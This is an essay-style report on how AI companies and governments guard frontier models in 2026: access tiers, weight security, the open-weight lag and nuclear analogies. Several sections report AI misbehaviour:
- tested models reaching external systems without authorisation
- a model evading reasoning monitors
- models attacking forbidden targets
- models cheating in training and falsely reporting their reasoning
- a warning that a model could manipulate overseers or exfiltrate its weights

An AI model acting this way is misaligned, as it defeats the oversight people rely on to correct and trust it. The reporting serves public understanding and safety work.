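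Since October, Anthropic has admitted security professionals through a permanent scheme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
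| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test a system | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a selfie. An organisation that wants to test systems by attacking them must confirm that it runs background checks and show evidence of its expertise, such as staff certificates or published research. Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier with the US government. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the same company will judge the new application.

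Anthropic moved the existing Glasswing members into the top tier. If all the roughly 200 organisations used their full allowance, about 5,000 people would have access. At the illustrative rate of one leak per 10,000 years of service, there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one of these people let an outsider in within a year. The Vesti.bg article mentioned reports of unauthorised users in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Unlike knowledge of a bomb design, this access can be revoked, because Anthropic can close an account.

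### Guarding the weights

Closing an account does not stop a thief who has a model's weights (its parameters) and enough computing power, because the thief can run the model without filters or vetting. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so stealing the weights of the public product would also give the thief the restricted one.

The usual yardstick for protecting weights is a set of five security levels that RAND published in 2024. Each is defined by the attackers it should stop:

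1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies.
5. Those agencies' top-priority operations.

RAND's researchers thought that level 5 was not yet achievable, and that reaching it would take years and require help from national security agencies. They advised companies to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. This is difficult for a business that runs its model in many data centres to serve millions of customers.

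Limiting outgoing traffic makes a model's weights slow to steal because the files are so large. At 10 megabits a second, a thief would need about nine days to copy a terabyte of weights. Anthropic adopted such limits in 2025, but did not claim that its security standard at the time would stop a determined state or a sophisticated insider. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of its Astra model and isolated its systems more strictly, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

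### Watching the users and the model

Vetting only establishes who someone is when they apply, so developers also monitor what users do afterwards. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default. Some customers with an existing exemption can still use the model without the 30-day retention, which leaves less evidence if one of them misuses it.

Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares these checks with the ones banks make on their customers. A bank learns what a customer normally does and looks more closely at anything unusual. The comparison may also help explain why the checks frustrate security professionals, since someone paid to attack a client's network will look much like a criminal. Helton was unsure whether Anthropic wanted to prevent harm or to protect itself from lawsuits.

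In 2026, models being tested also accessed external systems without authorisation. Earlier custodians had to stop viruses escaping and secrets leaking, but they did not have to guard something that could work out its own way past their defences. OpenAI says that making its research systems more secure has brought great cost and delay.

OpenAI now checks its models' actions and written reasoning, and can stop a task when something looks wrong. This depends on the reasoning being informative, and OpenAI's own results on that are mixed. Astra stayed within its permitted limits more reliably than its predecessor, but it was also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Its better behaviour reduces the need for monitoring, but its control over its reasoning makes that improvement harder to confirm.

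In a test that surrounded a difficult task with easy but forbidden targets, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of those targets in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for the previous version. Even the lower rate would produce about 700 violations in a million such runs. OpenAI saw no violations in the test after it added its safety instructions.

### Should some models stay inside?

On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies' unreleased models could be released safely. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), researchers worried mainly that more capable models were better at cheating in training to earn a higher score, and that some gave false accounts of their reasoning to satisfy the people checking it.

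Some of the employees thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. A third possibility was to keep the strongest models for the companies' own use. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a milder version, in which customers would get limited access through business and scientific applications. The sources were anonymous and the models are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how widespread these views are or whether the fears are justified.

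Internal use would be much stricter custody than trusted access. It would keep the model from malicious customers, but it wouldn't contain a model that misbehaves, and it would leave the strongest capabilities to the staff of one company. Anthropic partly conceded this when it replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. It said it was willing to slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* reports that some employees doubted this about their employers and feared that executives would put profit before safety.

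OpenAI could point to some evidence of restraint. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But it released that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, a week before the Axios report. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until they can be reliably controlled. Neither company had announced a general halt.

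### Companies or governments?

The companies argue that they should choose users themselves because they can act quickly and know their models best. They also have a commercial interest. Fortune reported that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months for access. Anthropic's first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so its choice of partners could affect which firms win business as well as which systems are safe.

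Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation, told TIME that nobody lets companies decide how much toxic pollution may go into a child's drinking water. He wanted government to decide, even if it sometimes decides badly. This is a good argument about who has the right to set the limit, and it fits Dahl's view that technical knowledge does not give experts moral authority, but it doesn't show that a government would draw up a better list.

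On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. The government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

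That same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners that the government had individually approved. The Next Web (2026) called it the first American launch under a government-managed access list. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI said this was not its preferred way to release a model. The government lifted the restriction in July after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

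Those tests meant officials did not have to rely only on the company for information. But the government still had no settled standards for releasing such models, and foreigners lost access overnight for reasons they could not examine. Batalis had already warned that it is harder to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher outside American institutions. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by law, according to XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

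### The objection to any gatekeeper

Other critics object to gatekeeping by either companies or officials. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist whose family lived under a dictatorship in Egypt, thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk (*Plural AI*, 2026). He compares AI to the printing press rather than to nuclear weapons, and notes that Pope Alexander VI wanted full control of the presses in 1501. He argues that competition between several companies would be much safer than a monopoly, and that open-weight models would help further by letting defenders everywhere protect their own systems.

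Naam expects defence to win in the long run, but he thinks attackers will have the advantage for a while because defenders take time to install new protection. Trusted access is meant to cover that period, so his argument is stronger against permanent restriction than against a delay of some months. He would change his mind if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material risk of human extinction. Much of his disagreement with people who want tighter control is about how large that risk is.

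On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a letter supporting open-weight models, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. They argued that wider access would promote security and prosperity. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all signed, although they were also launch partners in Project Glasswing. A company can consistently support open models in general and still want access to a particular model restricted. Supporting open models also suits companies that sell chips and computing to whoever runs them.

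A second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out four days later with more than 1,300 signatures. It asked the American government to support an international effort to make slowing AI development possible. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that the two letters together lead to a two-tier arrangement, in which everyone depends on AI while a few companies own the strongest systems and help write the rules. Publishing model weights would not remove that dependence, because running large models takes chips and data centres that few organisations own. If a published model turned out to be dangerous, no one could recall or repair every copy.

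The Dossier's *AI Is for All Americans, Not Just the Gatekeepers* calls the people who choose the trusted users "a small, credentialed priesthood". The label fits in one respect, since the companies choose who belongs and voters cannot remove them. It would fit better if the companies kept their best models for themselves. Sebeok's atomic priesthood was meant to hide the truth behind a legend, but Anthropic and OpenAI advertise what their models can do and invite people to apply for access. They also say they want to admit more people as their safeguards improve.

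### Which outside checks bind?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could examine unreleased models, which customers and journalists cannot do. But a company that invites them voluntarily can also limit what they see or ask them to leave.

Six companies, including these two, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. They agreed to internal controls and an outside auditor, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Tom's Hardware describes it as a promise to "self-police".

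Some safety requirements are set by law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also disclose how much outside evaluators contributed to their assessments, but they do not have to hire an auditor. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes further on security by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately against attack.

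These laws concern what developers must disclose and how carefully they must behave, and they let the companies choose their users. The American export order did override a company's choice, but officials imposed it by letter and withdrew it 18 days later.

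## Could custody of AI last for generations?

An AI company can choose who uses its own model, but it can't stop another developer from building a similar one and publishing the weights. A restricted release therefore keeps a capability scarce only until open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up. In 2026 they were a few months behind.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

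Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap on the index was about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the lag in October 2025 as about three months.

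Hacking ability is more relevant here, because it is the main reason companies have restricted their models. In July the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short security tasks and on multi-step attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. In AISI's unpublished tests of models from 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

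AISI warned that this did not show how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April. Later in July, AISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, with the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts the model well below the best closed models. In one simulated attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

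In a newer analysis from October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated a lag of 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in general scores by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

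| Measured by | What was compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks and networks | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber capability | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General capability | December 2026 | 3 months (Chinese leader), 6 months (American leader) |

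These figures don't show a clear trend, because they come from different tests, and the lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

*How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the public ones also understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two. Part of the difference may arise because some of the outside companies that host open models for testers run them badly. Even if the true gap were double Epoch AI's figure of four months, it would still be well under a year.

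### What a few months can buy

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. Once that time ends, it can't be restored, because nobody can recall every copy of a published model, and users can remove the safeguards its developers trained into it.

Suppose that organisations take a year on average to install new protection, and that installation times follow an exponential distribution. Then 28 per cent would have finished after four months, 44 per cent after seven and 53 per cent after nine. Lengthening the lag from four months to nine would therefore protect nearly twice as many organisations, which is a good reason to try, but almost half would still be unprotected when the open models caught up.

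A 25-year generation is 50 times as long as a six-month lag. A company that kept building stronger models could still have something to guard throughout, but that would be its lead over competitors, and each particular capability would stay secret only briefly.

Defenders can also lose part of their lead by using it. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before users receive the updated browser. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore exploit a flaw that a stronger model found, unless the fix reaches users quickly.

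A scare over encryption shows short-term custody working fairly well. In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its findings about lattices, the mathematics behind some newer encryption methods. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts how rumours of a catastrophic break spread before the company published. A group of experts then concluded that the proposed attack would take more computing than known attacks, so it posed no practical threat to the new standards. The private review gave experts time to check the work, but the secrecy also contributed to the rumours.

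American security agencies seem to expect only the same kind of delay. In a joint statement on 2 December, they said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, without naming the systems. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. But they expected criminals and hostile states to get such capabilities eventually, and wanted companies to upgrade their systems before then.

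### Keeping the weights from thieves

Several proposals would make the lag longer. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat advanced AI as they treat the means of making nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Their non-proliferation plan, aimed mainly at keeping AI from terrorists and small pariah states, calls for tracking AI chips, protecting model weights from theft, and making AI companies detect and refuse malicious requests, much as DNA suppliers screen orders.

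Protecting a closed model's weights would remove the quickest way to get its abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues consider fixing known flaws in a company's computers a manageable technical job. They are less confident about insiders, who may leak for ideological reasons, and about how much security a company can add before it slows its own research.

However, securing a model's weights does not stop a competitor from building a similar model and giving it away. It also does little to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, because a customer can collect those answers without having the weights. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October, and that DeepSeek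 was having difficulty with such measures.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also predicts that governments will deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. To keep this deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centres more transparent to rivals. That may be hard to combine with tight information security, since the access inspectors need for reassurance could also reveal something worth copying.

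### Chips as the scarce input

Nuclear secrets leaked, but bomb material stayed hard to get. Some researchers hope that control of AI chips could similarly limit who can build advanced AI. Training a leading model takes many chips, and few companies can make the best ones. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments monitor shipments, keep inventories, add features that reveal a chip's location, and check that owners have really scrapped their old chips.

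Some evidence suggests that restricting chips slows developers down. In late 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened rules on Asian data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware, the developer of GLM reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese developers' lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine if measures against distillation also work. One developer's delays are weak evidence for this forecast, and a few weeks later Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three months behind.

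Controls also encourage their targets to make their own chips. DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on Huawei's chips. These will not quickly replace Nvidia's, since by Tom's Hardware's figures one of Nvidia's newest chips can do about 25 times as much low-precision arithmetic as Huawei's next chip. But the gap may not last for a human generation.

A more basic problem with relying on chips for custody is that running a finished model takes far fewer of them than training it. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year. Controls on large chip purchases might delay the first dangerous model, but they would do little to stop people from using a compact one once it was published.

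### One project under one board

Having fewer developers would also lengthen the lag. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what would make it safer for the American government to bring the most advanced AI development into a single project, but takes no position on whether it should. The Defense Production Act might let a president direct so much computing to the project that nobody else could train a leading model, though lawyers dispute how far that power goes.

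A board of technical experts would supervise the project. Congress would give the board legal authority to approve or forbid important steps, such as training a new model or letting an existing one do more. Staff or leadership could trigger an emergency pause. The developers would have to show at set points that it was safe to continue. An employee who disagreed could have a representative argue the case, so the board would not need to know who had complained.

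Hastings-Woodhouse borrows part of the design from a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

This is closer to the custodial body described in earlier sections than the companies' own programmes are. Legislators would grant its authority and could revoke it. But its members would qualify through their technical knowledge, so Dahl's objection to rule by experts applies to them too.

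The project would also control only one country's developers, while many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In response, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a division to track adversaries' progress and prepare for crises, including stolen weights, threats of military action and an attempt by insiders to seize power. She also wants the project to be able to give up the race if it can't make its models safe. This could be hard, since a government that had set up the project to beat its rivals would have to stop it while they continued.

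### Could a government classify AI research?

Securing a model's weights protects that model, but a competitor who learns how a laboratory trained it can make another. Mark and Scher therefore examine whether the United States could classify AI research much as it classifies nuclear secrets, which fall under a legal category called Restricted Data. Government agencies would decide which methods were too dangerous to publish, and a researcher who published them anyway would face penalties like those for revealing other classified information.

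The First Amendment to the American constitution, which protects free speech, is the main legal obstacle. It clearly protects academic research and probably protects commercial research, though perhaps less strongly. Forbidding publication in advance is a "prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be hard for a paper on training methods, because the paper would usually lead to harm only if somebody later used the method to build a model and somebody misused that model.

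Mark and Scher think the US Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They draw on a 1990s case in which a mathematician, Bernstein, wanted to publish an encryption program that the government treated as a weapon under its export rules. A district court held that his software was speech. On their reading, the appeals court did not extend this to code that only instructs a machine. The case never became a binding precedent, so the question remains open.

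If they are right, American law would make it easier to stop someone from publishing a dangerous file than from explaining how to make it. A licensing scheme for releasing models would also be easier to defend than classifying research. Under the scheme, companies would have to show a model was safe before publishing its weights or selling access, roughly as drug companies do with a medicine. Congress would have to pass a new law to create it, and Mark and Scher worry that the regulator's procedures would be too slow for the technology.

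Even a classification law that survived a court challenge would bind only people within reach of American courts. It might keep foreign teams behind for longer if American laboratories were well ahead and their methods were hard to rediscover, but the open-weight models of 2026 suggest that capable teams abroad can follow within months.

### Opening models by degrees

All of these measures treat publication as a loss. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes instead that developers open their models in stages, depending on the evidence that each is safe. They would publish a model's weights only after a rigorous assessment showed that they could manage the risks, and would limit or withhold access to any model that failed. Researchers and small companies would get the benefits of openness where the danger was low.

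A scheme like this needs almost every capable developer to join. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They found no common standard for deciding whether to release a model, and licences that forbid certain uses are hard to enforce. Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, although the licence prohibited this.

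Commercial incentives might bring more developers in. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American laboratories commit to publishing capable models regularly, after an independent risk evaluation. In return, they would be allowed to cooperate against theft and distillation without breaking antitrust law. The institute mainly wants American models to replace Chinese ones. Its plan might shorten the lag for ordinary abilities while giving evaluators a chance to hold back dangerous ones. However, the institute admits that few models will be both safe enough to publish and good enough to compete.

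### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that do this and found that they often drew lessons from failures. One of these works, by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue against delaying AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Ord expected that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the important ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work. The lag in 2026 is consistent with this, though the companies' security was probably not that tight.

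Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy among developers also damages an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that rivals would need for an agreement. The failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, suggests a further difficulty. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. Most of the proposals above would lock in such a lead, because the countries that now make the best chips and models would decide who else could have them.

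The differences matter more for custody than the similarities do:

- **Copying.** A model is software, so a thief or a publisher can make another copy for almost nothing. A country that stole a bomb design still needed years of industrial work.
- **Ownership.** Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start.
- **Civilian use.** AI has uses throughout the economy, so restrictions affect far more people than a ban on bomb parts does.
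- **Agreement about the danger.** Governments still disagree about the risks of AI, and have had no shock comparable to Hiroshima.
- **Material.** Chips are the nearest thing to uranium, but they are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect. Uranium also has no equivalent of published weights, which can undo the controls on hardware.

Some researchers whose work Hatz reviewed are more hopeful about the last point. Baker thinks governments could make verifying an AI treaty about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one if they focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an agreement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which a limited number of countries would have advanced AI, accept rules on its use and share the benefits. Critics say such clubs would deepen the divide between countries that have the technology and countries that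 don't.

Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, helps people avoid old mistakes and makes ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. This seems right, but it means nuclear history is more useful for raising questions about AI than for making forecasts. Custody of AI could last for generations only if some input stayed scarce after the information leaked, as bomb material did. Nobody has yet shown that chips will stay scarce in this way.

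### When the guarded thing can act

An AI model might act against its custodians, whereas a smallpox sample can escape only by accident, such as through a duct, or with human help. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful model might manipulate its overseers, or copy its own weights to computers outside their control, perhaps before its training was complete. It might also speed up AI research until people could no longer follow the work well enough to monitor it.

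Some precautions can protect a model from theft and also prevent it from escaping. Mark and Scher compare them with the safety features that American regulators require in nuclear reactors, and suggest isolating the most advanced models from outside networks and building in barriers against escape. But isolation makes a model less useful, and a company that sells access to millions of customers can't isolate its model completely.

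Secrecy may not help much against this danger, because a model that escapes from its developers is a threat even if no one has stolen its design, and the people best placed to notice a problem may be outsiders. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats a loss of control in one country as a threat to every other. On that view, foreign governments have a legitimate interest in how well the custodians do their job, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect some to resort to sabotage if alarmed enough.

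The custodians may also come to depend on what they guard. Hastings-Woodhouse expects a centralised project to use AI systems for AI safety research. She wants the board to set firm limits on those systems' authority and to supervise them more closely as they speed up the work. Otherwise the humans might still have the formal power to stop the project but no longer understand it.

### Knowledge that needs no apprentice

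Bomb designers passed on their judgement through years of shared work, so it was easy to lose and hard to steal. An AI model stores what it has learned in its weights, as Özcan and colleagues explain, and a copy of the weights contains all of it. When Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a network, it did work that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Someone who copied the model could use it without learning the expert's skill, so the need for tacit knowledge, which slowed some nuclear programmes, offers much less protection here.

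The same property could help custodians who need to preserve knowledge. AISI notes that a downloaded model is a dependable base for its users, because the provider can't change or retire it. In principle, a later generation could question a preserved model about work that nobody alive had done. Los Alamos already uses language models to help its staff search old weapons documents, though the documents remain the authority.

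A model would be a risky substitute for trained successors. It can give wrong advice, as models did in the virus-building trial. It can also change unnoticed when people adapt it to new uses. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by training it further, and standard tests often missed the damage. Custodians who relied on a model would still need people who knew the subject well enough to tell when it was wrong.
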